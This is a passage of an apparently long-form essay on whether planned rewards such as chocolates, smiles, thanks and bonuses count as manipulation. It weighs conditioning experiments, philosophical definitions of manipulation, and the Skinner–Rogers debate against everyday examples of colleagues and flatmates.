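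William Brewer reviewed the wider literature in his 1974 paper *There is no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans*. He argued that adults in these experiments form a conscious idea of what leads to what, and then act on it if they want the result. One piece of evidence was that a conditioned response often disappears as soon as the experimenter tells people that the shocks or rewards have ended. If the response were automatic, an announcement shouldn't be enough to stop it.

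Not all behaviourists accepted this. Salzinger (2008), in *Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, concedes that many of the later experiments were too obvious. In a typical one, people saw three pronouns and a verb, chose a pronoun to make a sentence, and heard "right" or something similar when they chose the one the experimenter had in mind. After a few trials they told themselves which pronoun to use, and Salzinger agrees that they were following a rule. He maintains that experiments on continuous speech are different. In interviews, he and his colleagues used verbal rewards to get both schizophrenia patients and other people to make more statements about their feelings, and he counts this as conditioning without awareness. He has a stake in the argument, since several of the experiments he relies on are his own, but his point about speech is fair, because a rule is much harder to find in a conversation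 than in a list of pronouns.

In *Verbal concept "Mediators" as simple operants*, Verplanck called the dispute regrettable and complained that psychologists kept repeating the same unsuitable experiments with minor changes.

More recent experimenters have controlled what people can notice by flashing cues too briefly to see. In 2008, *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* reported that unseen cues could guide instrumental conditioning, which is learning from the consequences of one's actions. In *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015) had people try to win money and avoid losing it on the basis of such cues. Participants learned only if they were attending to where the cue appeared.

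Later results went against the idea that people can learn from cues they don't see. Lina Skora and colleagues found no such learning in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (2021). A 2022 study, *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, confirmed this and also recorded people's heartbeats, which slowed after a wrong choice only when the person had seen the cue.

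These experiments bear only indirectly on Martin. He can see the chocolate and hear what he has just said, and he might miss only the connection between them. Other researchers have hidden the reward itself. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on fish pain and animal sentience, describes former opioid addicts who pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they said they couldn't feel them. In another study, people squeezed a handgrip harder after a subliminal picture of a large sum of money than after a small one. But the experimenters had told these people what to do, and according to the review, nobody knows whether they would have learned to do it from unnoticed rewards alone.

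Martin could therefore become gentler without noticing why, but the evidence that adults learn this way is weak. Most people who changed in the early experiments had noticed at least part of what was happening. Verplanck's own *The operant conditioning of human motor behavior* fits this pattern. He and a class had more success reproducing Greenspoon's effect once people had to respond to the reward in some way, which made it hard to overlook.

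The experiments also have a limitation that matters more here than the quarrel about awareness, which is that none of the people in them had refused to do what earned the reward. Nobody minds saying plural nouns. Verplanck's friends and roommates gave more of the opinions they already had, and he admits that they cared deeply about few of the topics. Spielberger found that even people who had worked out the rule tended to follow it only if they wanted the experimenter's approval. Likewise, if Martin works out what the chocolates are for, he can eat them and go on being blunt.

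### Incentives and habits

The reader who objected to secret sweets distinguished incentives from habits. A person responds to an incentive because he expects an action to bring him something he wants, so he must have noticed the connection, at least roughly. A habit is something he does because he has often done it in similar circumstances, whether or not he still expects to gain by it. The reader thought Yudkowsky had acquired a habit, since he apparently went on being nice after the M&Ms stopped.

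Psychologists distinguish habits from actions aimed at a reward by making the reward unappealing. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food repellent by pairing it with illness. Rats with moderate training pressed less when they next had the lever, even though it no longer delivered food that could have put them off. They were acting on what they expected to get. Adams found that rats with much longer training pressed about as often as before.

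The same effect has been difficult to produce in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to turn people's rewarded actions into habits by giving them more practice. People do form habits, but a laboratory session may be too short to create one, and an afternoon of being rewarded with M&Ms probably is too. Yudkowsky may have stayed pleasant because people were nicer to him in return, which would be a new reward rather than a habit.

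If a reward works only as an incentive, an unwilling target has some protection. Martin might soften his remarks for a week because he likes chocolate, then decide that the chocolate isn't worth it and go back to being blunt. A habit gives him less protection, because it could persist after he had lost interest in the reward. This can happen even if he understood the scheme from the start. Suppose his team had told him about the chocolates, and he had played along for a year as a joke. He might then find himself softening his criticism in meetings without chocolate, even when he would much rather be frank.

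A person can know about the reward from the beginning, and see every chocolate, without foreseeing the habit it will create. If Martin's team foresaw the habit and kept quiet, they withheld the fact that mattered most to him, since he didn't want to change. If they didn't foresee it either, the habit would be an unwelcome surprise to Martin, but it would be hard to accuse them of hiding it.

### Rewards as messages

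A reward can also tell someone what the giver wants. When two-year-old Alex uses the toilet for the first time, his delighted parents give him a hug and some sweets. He might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that it must be the right thing to do because his parents rewarded it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues give this example in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, where they tested which of these two kinds of learner people have in mind when they give rewards.

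A learner who treats rewards as messages would usually behave the same way as one who wants as many rewards as possible. Ho and colleagues separated the two with a task in which someone teaches a dog, Fido, to walk along a path to the house without trampling the flowerbeds. The obvious method is to give him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. If Fido takes the biscuits as messages, he will learn the route and go inside. But if he wants as many biscuits as possible, he will learn to step back and forth forever, because each step back lets him earn another biscuit by stepping forward.

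In the model of the biscuit-lover, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best rewards that can follow. Suppose a forward step earns 1, a backward step earns 0, and a reward's value is multiplied by 0.9 for each step the dog has to wait. If he is three steps from the door, walking straight in is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. He does better by never going home, because going back and forth forever earns a biscuit on every other step, which is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² and so on, or about 5.26.

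The other learner treats the rewards as evidence of which behaviour his owner is trying to teach. He starts with some idea of what that behaviour might be, then considers how likely each biscuit would be under each possibility. The probability of a target behaviour π given the history of rewards is proportional to P(π) × ∏ P(*f* | *s*, *a*, π), where *f* is the feedback for taking action *a* in situation *s*. For this dog, a biscuit for every forward step is a clear sign that he should keep going, and he has no reason to turn round.

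Ho and colleagues ran three sets of experiments. In the first, people gave feedback on individual actions by virtual dogs. In the second, they taught one dog that the experimenters had programmed to improve over time. In the third, they taught learning programs that treated the feedback either as something to maximise or as a signal. People strongly tended to reward each correct step, even though this created loops that a reward-maximising learner could exploit. They used rewards mainly to tell the learner that an action was correct.

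The people in these experiments were giving rewards, so the results don't show how people interpret the rewards they receive. But some of the Harvard students talked as if the rewards had been messages. One said, "I knew you liked cities, states, and countries, and so I said them." This student had worked out what the experimenter wanted and was being obliging, rather than simply responding to a pleasant noise.

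If Martin reads the chocolates this way, he learns nothing from them that his team hasn't already told him. He knows that they want him to be gentler, and he disagrees. A new employee who had never heard the argument might learn more, but she might also conclude that everyone in the office is expected to speak gently, when only a few people on one team would like it. When a reward works as a message, the target can consider and possibly reject it, but it can also mislead her, as any other message can.

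### Influence that bypasses reason

This variety is a problem for definitions that say manipulation bypasses reason. The philosopher Eric Cave, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, distinguishes "concerns", which are conscious attitudes in favour of something, from unconscious motives. He calls it motive manipulation when someone influences another person by engaging their unconscious motives. His examples include "quasi-hypnotic techniques" and "crude behavioral conditioning". He does not claim that all manipulation works this way.

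If the chocolates make Martin gentler without his thinking about it, his team has manipulated him in Cave's sense. If he notices the pattern and says kind things because he wants more chocolate, they are engaging a conscious concern. His colleagues would have done the same thing in both cases, and his behaviour might look the same too, so whether they manipulated him would depend on what went on in his mind, which they couldn't observe.

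The encyclopedia objects that defining manipulation as bypassing reason is too strict, because even charm, nagging and guilt leave the target some ability to deliberate. It adds that popular and sometimes philosophical accounts of conditioning almost certainly exaggerate its power "wildly". The experiments support this objection. If adults seldom learn from rewards without noticing anything, a definition that relies on crude conditioning will apply to very few of the rewards people give one another, and will miss most of those that their targets later resent.

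Habits create the opposite problem. Most people say "thank you" without deliberating, because parents and teachers smiled at them for it when they were small. If an influence is manipulative whenever it leads people to do something without deliberating any more, then nearly everyone who brings up a polite child is a manipulator. A defender of the definition could answer that only the influence has to bypass reason, not the behaviour it produces years later, but influences on small children often do bypass reason.

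Other philosophers have loosened the idea so that manipulation need only introduce something non-rational into a person's decision. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The looser idea covers Martin's chocolates more easily, since chocolate is no reason to think that gentle criticism is better. But as the encyclopedia points out, a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs can also influence people non-rationally, even when it tells them nothing new, and it is not obviously manipulative. Philosophers who hold this view would still have to say which non-rational influences pervert a decision.

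### Influence that the target does not see

Defining manipulation by secrecy avoids the need to settle what counts as rational. In 1981 the political theorist Alan Ware described manipulation as influence whose target does not know or understand how she is being influenced. Martin fits this description until he works out what the chocolates are for, and so does almost anyone who has received a smile. Daniel, the flatmate who took up cooking, might not understand how much Ruth's company at dinner affected him, even if she had planned nothing and just enjoyed the food. Unless the definition also requires a plan, it makes ordinary social reinforcement manipulative whenever people do not understand how it affects them.

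Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target not only isn't conscious of but also "couldn't easily become aware of". By this definition, Martin's team probably didn't manipulate anyone, because a man who keeps receiving chocolates straight after his kind remarks could easily work out why. The nods and words of agreement that Verplanck's students used are more likely to count, because they are harder to notice. Verplanck had designed the experiment himself and still failed to notice when someone tried it on him. The rewards most likely to count as manipulation are therefore the least conspicuous ones, which are also the ones that people exchange all day without meaning anything by them.

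Alan Strudler thinks that someone manipulates a person if they change the person's behaviour by a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain", though he thinks manipulation can take other forms too. Applying this test requires asking what would have happened if the person had known about the chain.

Yudkowsky evidently knew about the M&Ms when he explained his three pleasant weeks, and if he was happy to be nicer, knowing may have made little difference. Martin would probably have gone straight back to being blunt on finding out. People who approve of the behaviour a reward encourages have less reason to resist when they learn about the reward. Strudler's condition therefore tends to apply when the target did not want the behaviour, even though it is not stated in terms of what the target wanted.

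But the connection is loose. Suppose a nervous speaker wants to get through her first lecture, and a friend in the front row nods and smiles to encourage her. If she knew that he had planned to nod however badly it went, the nods might do nothing for her. His encouragement works only because she doesn't know, so by Strudler's test he has manipulated her. Some people would accept that and say he was being kind, but many would hesitate to call it manipulation. Those who hesitate seem to count it in his favour that she wanted the result.

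A person can also notice the reward without knowing the trainer's purpose. Radim Belohrad argues that a manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". Suppose Martin notices which remarks earn a chocolate and asks about it, and a colleague tells him that she is just using up leftovers from a party. He now knows what he has to say to get a chocolate, but has been misled about why. On Belohrad's view this is manipulation, and it seems a better candidate than the version in which nobody says anything. However, most rewards come without an explanation, and it is often unclear what intention someone projects by giving a chocolate or a smile, especially when the reward is friendliness itself.

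### Nagging and guilt trips

Nagging is a problem for Whitfield's definition because people call it manipulative even when its purpose is obvious. Every definition based on secrecy has this problem, and the encyclopedia gives guilt trips as another example. Martin's team could stop giving him chocolates and instead sigh loudly every time he criticised someone, until he gave in for the sake of peace. He would know what they were doing and why, and might well feel more manipulated than he had by the chocolates.

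Someone who thinks secrecy is what makes influence manipulative can reply that guilt trips do hide something. If the team exaggerates how upset a junior colleague was, Martin knows what they want but doesn't know that he has less to feel guilty about than they suggest. This reply works for some guilt trips, but not for plain nagging, where there may be nothing hidden. The defender could also say that nagging is only pressure and that people misuse the word "manipulation" when they apply it to nagging. That would be consistent, but it keeps the definition by rejecting one of the most familiar uses of the word.

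Shlomo Cohen avoids the choice by treating manipulation as a matter of degree. His 2025 book lists features that make an influence more or less like the clearest examples of manipulation, including a lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target, and departure from what people would expect in the situation. None of them is necessary. On this view, the secret chocolates are more manipulative for Martin than they would be for a man who wanted to become gentler, and open nagging can still count as manipulation because it has other features on the list.

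Secrecy alone cannot explain why people call a reward manipulative when it leads someone into behaviour he did not want. People can call open pressure manipulative too, and many unnoticed rewards are ordinary encouragement. But secrecy matters more when the target is unwilling, because an unwilling person who knows what is happening can usually resist. If Martin's team had told him they would give him a chocolate for every kind remark, he could have laughed and stayed as he was. They had already asked him openly and he had said no, so keeping quiet about the chocolates let them avoid asking again.

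## Friendliness used as a reward

Martin could easily have asked a colleague why she kept passing him chocolates. But people hardly ever ask why someone smiled at them, because they assume the other person likes them or is glad to see them. If the other person is smiling to change their behaviour, they may be wrong about that person's feelings as well as unaware of the plan.

The 2012 argument about Sutherland's kisses produced two examples of friendliness used as a reward. In one, an office worker, here called Helen, wants her colleagues to visit her desk more often. She smiles at everyone who comes over, offers them treats she keeps on the desk, and is nicer to them there than elsewhere. She tells nobody about her plan. The participant who made up the example saw nothing unethical in it.

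The other example came from someone who objected to training adults without their consent. Suppose a colleague asks about your children only because she wants to change how you behave, and not out of politeness or interest in the answer. The objector called this manipulative and insincere, and thought it reflected badly on her even if she wasn't exactly wronging you.

The objector found Helen creepy too, while admitting that her conduct didn't seem quite unethical, and imagined sitting opposite someone who faked affection to steer people. But another participant pointed out that a person who wants visitors is probably pleased when they come, so Helen's smile can be both a sincere response and a reward. This defence doesn't apply to the colleague who asks about your children, because she has no interest in them.

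Helen's behaviour away from her desk is harder to defend. If she is just as pleased to meet people in the corridor but hides it so that they will come to her desk instead, her blank looks are dishonest, even though her smiles are honest. Any plan to reward one behaviour and not another creates this temptation, because the trainer may have to hold back warmth she feels. Ruth avoids it only if she has nothing to be warm about on the evenings when Daniel doesn't cook.

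Helen's defender agreed that the question about the children was insincere and manipulative, but not that it had to be unethical. After all, asking just to be polite is also insincere, and few people condemn that, probably because both the asker and the parent know the convention. A parent who hears the question in a lift knows that "fine, thanks" is enough of an answer. The colleague with the plan, however, needs the parent to think she is really interested.

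The objector also believed, perhaps too hopefully, that fake friendliness backfires at work once people see through it. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta had people read a clothes shop's leaflet praising their sense of style, although the shop was plainly sending everyone the same compliment to sell clothes. People discounted the praise when they had time to think, but their quick judgements of the shop were more favourable than their considered ones. Seeing through flattery evidently doesn't cancel all its effect, although a colleague you see every day has more to lose than a shop does.

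### Treating adults as children

The objector first held that no one should train other people without their explicit consent, and later called such training disrespectful rather than evil. In the objector's view, parents and teachers have to train children's feelings and habits because children can't yet think through what they do, but adults can. Rewarding an adult into a new habit therefore treats her as a child and bypasses her ability to reason. The objector compared this to using a dishonest argument to convince someone of something true. If a friend confessed to having planned such rewards, the objector would feel treated like a child or a dog, even if the results had been good.

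One reply was that arguing with people can be just as disrespectful. A woman who wants her husband to take dancing lessons might tell him that he is a clumsy, unattractive oaf and that lessons would make him less clumsy. She may sincerely believe every word, and she is appealing to his reason. The objector answered, correctly, that the insult makes this disrespectful, but the example still shows that giving someone reasons isn't enough to treat him with respect. Many adults would also rather have thanks than a lecture, as Scott apparently did.

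Another participant trains herself by locking the fridge against midnight snacks, shopping for food only when she is full, and praising herself for eating celery. She would welcome help from someone who loved her, even if the method had to be kept from her. She is hardly treating herself as a child, so rewards cannot be demeaning in themselves. The objector answered that anyone who helped her could safely assume her consent.

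The objection then comes down to who makes the decision. The philosopher Marcia Baron, quoted in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024), sees manipulativeness as partly a matter of arrogance. The manipulative person supposes "that others' decisions are for her to make". This fits Martin's team, who had heard his answer and went ahead anyway. It fits Ruth less well, although she could have avoided the charge altogether by telling Daniel that she would like him to cook more, explaining why, and then thanking him whenever he did. He would have had the same thanks, and also a chance to argue.

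One defender of planned rewards noticed that getting angry at the friend who confesses teaches him to keep quiet next time. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the anger is misplaced. Someone who admits to reading your diary may also learn from your anger to say nothing in future, and you would still be right to be angry.

### Everyone shapes everyone

The most common defence of Helen was that nobody can avoid doing what she does. One participant said that her every smile, frown, thank-you and complaint affects how other people behave, usually without their thinking about it. Since she can't stop influencing them, she would rather do it skilfully than clumsily.

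Julia Wise made a similar argument in her notes on *Don't Shoot the Dog*, a book about training animals and people by the former dolphin trainer Karen Pryor. The essay *Follow-up to Julia Wise on “Don’t Shoot The Dog”* quotes her observation that people already reinforce one another's behaviour all the time, including bad behaviour, so "you might as well notice what you're doing". Wise's four-year-old once set off home from the park without her parents, and Wise caught up with her halfway there. If they had walked on, running away would have got the girl home sooner. So Wise took her back to the park, where the girl said she wanted to go home, and they walked home together. According to Wise, she hasn't run off again.

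Wise had no neutral option, because carrying on home would have taught the girl something too. The same is true between adults. Daniel may cook more if Ruth thanks him and less if she eats in silence. A rule against ever reinforcing another adult's behaviour without explicit consent therefore fails, because nobody could keep it.

The argument works much less well as a defence of planning one's smiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, which makes the rival late. Jones could not have avoided all bumping, but that doesn't excuse the shove. Likewise, people are bound to influence one another in ways that have nothing to do with reasons, but it doesn't follow that they may do so on purpose.

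Jones's shove would be wrong even on an empty train, because he is harming a rival to get a job. Nobody would complain if he deliberately leaned against a stranger to stop her from falling, so the example doesn't show that deliberate influence is wrong. Helen's defenders still have to look at what she is doing and why, because the fact that people often influence each other by accident doesn't determine whether her influence is acceptable.

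Friendliness also differs from some other kinds of unavoidable influence. A surgeon describing an operation has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and the order may affect the patient's decision. Neither order is more natural, so the surgeon may as well think about which to choose. But a person deciding how to react to a meal has a natural starting point, which is to show roughly what she feels. Ruth can't prevent her pleasure from encouraging Daniel, but she can decline to adjust how much of it she shows for that purpose.

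This gets harder once she knows that her thanks make Daniel cook more, because she will then expect that effect whenever she thanks him, and she may be glad of it. But expecting an effect is different from choosing one's behaviour to produce it. If she would have thanked him just as warmly knowing that he was moving out the next day, her thanks don't depend on the plan to get him to cook more.

### Skinner's debate with Carl Rogers

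Skinner argued that control is inevitable in a 1956 debate with the psychotherapist Carl Rogers at a meeting of the American Psychological Association. *Science* published the debate as *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior*. Skinner held that people already control one another's behaviour in friendships, schools and governments, and that some control is unavoidable. He thought that refusing to design this control would only leave it to accident or to other people, who might have worse aims.

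Rogers accepted much of this. He agreed that psychologists were learning to predict and influence behaviour, and that he did so himself. As a therapist he set out to be warm, accepting and understanding, and his clients had little say in that. But he asked who would control whom, and for what purpose. He thought that science could not determine its own purposes, and that history gave little reason to trust whoever ended up with the power. He wanted his clients to become more self-directed and less rigid, so that they could make choices he had not made for them.

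Skinner doubted that any client ever became truly self-directed. He argued that Rogers would presumably step in if a client decided to become a better liar or to murder his boss, and so had not really given up control. This is a fair point, but stepping in to prevent a murder leaves a client many other choices, more than rewarding him for leaving his wife does.

Rogers's own therapy illustrates Skinner's claim well. In *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966), Charles Truax examined recordings of one of Rogers's successful cases. Rogers aimed to accept his clients whatever they said, but he was more empathic or warmer after some kinds of remark than after others, and the patient tended to make more of the remarks he favoured. This was only one patient, who might have changed for other reasons. But if even Rogers rewarded people selectively with his warmth, we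 can hardly expect Helen not to.

His question about purpose applies to her too. She might be especially warm when colleagues tell her she is wrong, to make them more willing to speak their minds. Or she might be warm only when they agree with her. She is equally deliberate in both cases, but the first leaves her colleagues freer to disagree with her, including about how she treats them.

### Thanks as a trick

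People learn something about a person from their smile, which they usually don't from a chocolate that person gives them. Friendliness is therefore a natural case to consider under definitions that treat manipulation as trickery. The most influential of these comes from the philosopher Robert Noggle, who in 1996 described beliefs, desires and emotions as three levers that a manipulator can operate. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks there is reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to what matters most. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

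On this view, an influence can avoid reasoning altogether without being manipulative. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, quotes two of Noggle's examples. In one, somebody describes starving children vividly to make you feel as sad about them as you should. In the other, a psychologist uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit what the patient already thinks he has reason to do. Noggle calls this therapy rather than manipulation. By the same reasoning, Ruth would not be manipulating the reluctant Daniel if she rewarded him, because he already thinks he should do his share.

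Claudia Mills defines manipulation more narrowly, as knowingly offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill objects that this misses manipulators who offer no reasons at all, such as a seller who bakes biscuits before a house viewing so that the smell will make buyers more inclined to make an offer. But she doesn't count it as manipulation when a baker puts fresh biscuits by an open window to draw in passers-by, because a delicious smell is a good reason to buy a biscuit but a poor reason to buy a house.

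In another of Barnhill's examples, a stubborn patient refuses his heart medicine until a nurse asks him flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. Barnhill thinks the nurse manipulates him, even though the medicine is good for him. She thinks asking someone out in the same flirtatious way need not be manipulative, because attraction is a proper reason to go on a date but not to take heart medicine.

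This suggests asking whether the friendliness is a sensible reason for the particular thing it brings about. A smile and something sweet are good enough reasons to spend five minutes at Helen's desk, but bad reasons to support her for promotion. If she is after that support, she is more like the seller than the baker. Ruth does well by this standard, since a flatmate's company and enjoyment are among the best reasons to cook her dinner.

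In his 2025 book, Noggle defines manipulation more broadly, as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or it can be acting against one's own better judgement, which he adds to cover pressure such as nagging. According to the encyclopedia, it is not yet clear whether manipulative pressure works this way. A person can sensibly give in to nagging just to get some peace.

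Suppose Ruth thanks Daniel for dinner. She may be grateful and say so without any plan. She may be equally grateful but time her thanks so that he will cook more. Or she may dislike his cooking and pretend to be grateful so that she doesn't have to cook. The definitions classify these three cases roughly as follows.

| Definition | Grateful, no plan | Grateful, with a plan | Pretending |
|---|---|---|---|
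| Noggle, 1996 | Not manipulation | Manipulation if she thinks he shouldn't want to cook, or if she means to mislead him about why she is thanking him | Manipulation |
| Mills | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, as long as her pleasure is a real reason for him to cook | Manipulation |
| Barnhill | Not manipulation | Manipulation if it distorts what he wants or feels in a way that is usually bad for people, or is likely to be bad for him now | Probably manipulation, unless pretending counts as lying, which she excludes |
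| Noggle, 2025 | Not manipulation | Manipulation if it works through a mistake, such as cooking when he thinks he ought to study | Manipulation |

The definitions give the same result for the outer columns. When Ruth pretends, Daniel's effort seems worthwhile to him because he wrongly thinks he is giving her pleasure. He is mistaken about that even if cooking is good for him.

Planned but sincere thanks are harder to classify, because Daniel is right that Ruth is grateful. He may be wrong to think she would have said so anyway. Whether that matters depends on how much of his pleasure comes from believing it. If he just likes to know that the food was good, he has lost nothing. But if he takes her staying at the table as a sign of growing friendship, when she stays only to keep him cooking, he has misunderstood something important, and her gratitude for the meal doesn't make up for it.

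### Whose standards count

In his 1996 definition of manipulation, Noggle judges the target's state by the influencer's standards. He thinks there may be no objective standard for when, say, anger is appropriate rather than annoyance. If the target's own standards counted, an influencer who didn't know them could never tell whether she was manipulating him. Noggle also wants manipulation to resemble lying, which depends on whether the speaker believes what he is saying.

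Werner objects that Noggle's definition excludes the people who most deserve to be called manipulators. He imagines a man named Egon who values only getting what he wants and sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state when they are most useful to him. Suppose Egon pretends to care about a colleague's children so that she will cover his shifts. He believes he is improving her, so by Noggle's definition he isn't manipulating her.

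The definition also wrongly counts some honest behaviour as manipulation. Werner points out that Egon might sometimes be honest or kind in spite of himself. He might thank the colleague sincerely when a little coldness would have kept her working harder. Since he believes this takes her further from her ideal state, the definition would count his honest thanks as manipulation.

Egon is an extreme case, but most people's ideas of what is good for others drift a little towards what suits themselves. Ruth may have persuaded herself that cooking is just what Daniel needs. The more thoroughly she has done so, the less manipulative she is by Noggle's definition. Surely her self-deception should make her more manipulative, or at least not less.

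Noggle later suggested using objective standards for public policy and the influencer's standards for judging individuals. Werner replies that this would split the concept in two, and that people would still find it hard to tell when an individual had manipulated them. He doesn't think a purely objective standard would work either. Ruth and Daniel might both conclude, after careful thought, that cooking was good for him. Under that standard, if they were mistaken, Ruth would have manipulated Daniel by encouraging him to cook.

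The problem is most serious when the thanks are planned but sincere, since the verdict can then depend on whether Daniel ought to want to cook. It matters much less when Ruth is pretending to like the food because, apart from Egon, almost everyone thinks it is bad to be wrong about whether your flatmate likes your food.

### Whether honest praise can damage closeness

*Follow-up to Julia Wise on "Don't Shoot The Dog"* raises a worry that none of these definitions covers. It describes a desire for closeness in which neither person holds back a private plan, though it admits that this is rarely practical. Suppose you use praise to get a housemate to share the chores. You then spend some of your time together thinking about when to praise them and what effect it will have. If they realise this, they start thinking about what you are training them to do and whether it is good for them. Even if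 all the praise is true, you are both paying less attention to each other because you are thinking about the training.

The author does not reject training itself, and remembers with pleasure learning jiu-jitsu from a demanding teacher. The student knew the teacher was shaping their behaviour and wanted it, and the teacher knew this. Neither had to hide anything. The housemate has not agreed to be trained, and may not know that anyone is training them.

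The objector in 2012 similarly thought that smiles and friendly questions matter to people partly because they express affection, and that using them to change someone's behaviour undermines that. The objector suspected that a smile either expresses affection or serves some further purpose. But people's motives are seldom so separate. Someone can say "thank you" both because she is grateful and because she hopes the other person will do it again. Helen may have started smiling to attract visitors, then found that she liked having them, and after a few months forgotten the plan.

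A private plan doesn't always harm a friendship, either. Someone organising a surprise party for a friend may spend weeks being careful what they say and misleading him, and he will probably be touched when he finds out. But the party is soon over and doesn't change him, whereas Ruth's plan has no obvious end and is meant to change what Daniel does. If Daniel learns of it, he may wonder which of their dinners that winter she enjoyed.

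The reply to Wise includes no measurements, so how often planned praise damages closeness is an open question. It probably depends on how much planning the praise takes. A person who reminds herself to say thank you more often, because she tends to forget, will hardly distract herself from her friends. Someone who decides before each conversation which remarks to smile at is likely to be tiring company and may well be lonely.

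### Whether the two sides disagree only about a word

The participants in 2012 used "manipulation" in different senses. One of Helen's sympathisers recommended seeing manipulation in as many of your own actions as possible, to help you separate those you approve of on reflection from those you don't. The objector used the word as an accusation. The objector can agree that everyone manipulates everyone if the word covers all influence. If it covers only disrespectful influence, Helen's sympathisers can agree that manipulation is wrong but deny that she is doing it.

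Both uses are well established. In the encyclopedia's example, nobody criticises a pilot for manipulating the controls. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues use "manipulation" to mean roughly any influence on other people. In ordinary conversation, though, people usually call an influence manipulation partly to criticise it.

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a test for how much a dispute depends on a word. The test is to ban the word and see whether people still disagree about any part of the original dispute. His opening example, from William James, is a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to the opposite side. James's friends argued over whether the man goes round the squirrel. If they describe where the man and the squirrel are without using the phrase "go round", they have nothing left to argue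 about.

If the two sides stop using the word "manipulation", they disagree about little in Helen's case. They agree that she is friendlier at her desk, wants visitors, and hasn't told anyone why. The objector didn't insist that she was acting wrongly. They mainly differ in how they would feel about such a plan. One participant expected to be grateful to a friend who had planned such rewards, if they both approved of the behaviour, and to joke about it the next time he smiled. The objector would be suspicious of the friend, and both may be right about how they would react.

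The test doesn't settle the disagreement about the colleague's question about the children. Both sides accept that she doesn't care about the answer and wants you to think she does. The objector considers this a moral fault in her even if it does you no harm. Helen's defender thinks that whether it is ethical to change someone's behaviour depends on whether they end up better or worse off. The defender compares it to breaking into a neighbour's house to turn off the water before it floods, which is ethical even though people are alarmed by anyone who studies how to break into their homes. But the neighbour is out and there is no time to ask, whereas the colleague is standing in front of you and could tell you what she wants.

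Banning "manipulation" isn't enough if the two sides then have the same quarrel about "disrespectful". If that word is banned too, they can still disagree about whether Ruth ought to tell Daniel what she has been doing, and whether she owes him an apology if he minds. Chalmers allows that some words, perhaps including "ought", may be too basic to replace with anything plainer. If "ought" is one of them, people can disagree about what Ruth ought to do while meaning the same thing by the word.

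Barnhill suggests elsewhere, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, that in applied ethics defining manipulation is often less important than identifying the feature that prompted the charge and asking whether it is a problem. With friendliness, that feature could be a pretended feeling, warmth that someone feels but holds back, or a plan used in place of a request. If Daniel discovered the plan and asked Ruth to stop, she would need to know which of these he minded, since he presumably wouldn't want her to stop thanking him for dinner.

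## A bonus for work the employee dislikes

Daniel can only guess what it means when Ruth stays at the table, but a cash bonus is less ambiguous. One participant in the 2012 argument described an employee who gets through a crisis at work by doing something they never want to do again. Their boss wants them to do it more often, so he gives them a large bonus and public praise, both on condition that they keep doing it.

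Suppose the employee, Nadia, works through three nights to rebuild a client's lost accounts and says afterwards that she would never do it again. Her boss, Owen, pays her an extra £2,000 and tells the whole office that she saved the firm. When another client has an emergency, he tells her she will get the same again if she takes it on. By the end of the year she has done it six times.

Martin had to work out what the chocolates were for, but Nadia knows what earns her the £2,000 and can turn it down. If she would rather have both the sleepless nights and the money than neither, she is better off by her own judgement, as long as we count the reward as well as the act.

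The hours may still be bad for Nadia. In 2021 researchers at the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated that people who work at least 55 hours a week have a 35 per cent higher risk of stroke than people who work 35 to 40. That estimate concerns people who work such hours routinely, so six weeks a year should do less damage. But she could still lose friends or a marriage over those weeks. The money arrives at the end of the month, while the harm builds up slowly and is easy to overlook when she decides whether the bonus is worth it.

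Harming someone isn't the same as manipulating them, though. A diving company that tells its welders the death rate and pays them well may harm some of them without manipulating any. It would be different if Owen had watched two people burn out in Nadia's job and kept quiet because he needed her to say yes. He would be relying on her ignorance, and she could complain about that even if she stayed healthy.

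### Whether the money is a real reason

The £2,000 gives Nadia a reason to rebuild accounts at three in the morning again, because she can spend the money on things she wants, but it is no reason for her to think the work is worthwhile in itself.

Joseph Raz, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that manipulation perverts a person's decisions and, unlike coercion, leaves her options alone. Nadia could already go home or work through the night for her usual pay. Owen has added the option of working through the night for £2,000 more, but he hasn't changed how she chooses, so on Raz's account he isn't manipulating her.

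This assumes that a bonus can change someone's options without changing how they choose between them, but the wording of the offer can affect how they choose. In a 2012 paper, the economists Tanjim Hossain and John List described an experiment in a Chinese electronics factory. They told some workers that they would earn a bonus if they met a production target, and told others that they had provisionally been awarded the same bonus and would lose it if they missed the target. Teams produced about 1 per cent more under the second wording, presumably because people mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining it. If Owen chose that wording for its effect, he would be giving Nadia a new option and also exploiting a quirk in how she judges it. But the effect of the wording is small, and most of a bonus's influence comes from the money itself.

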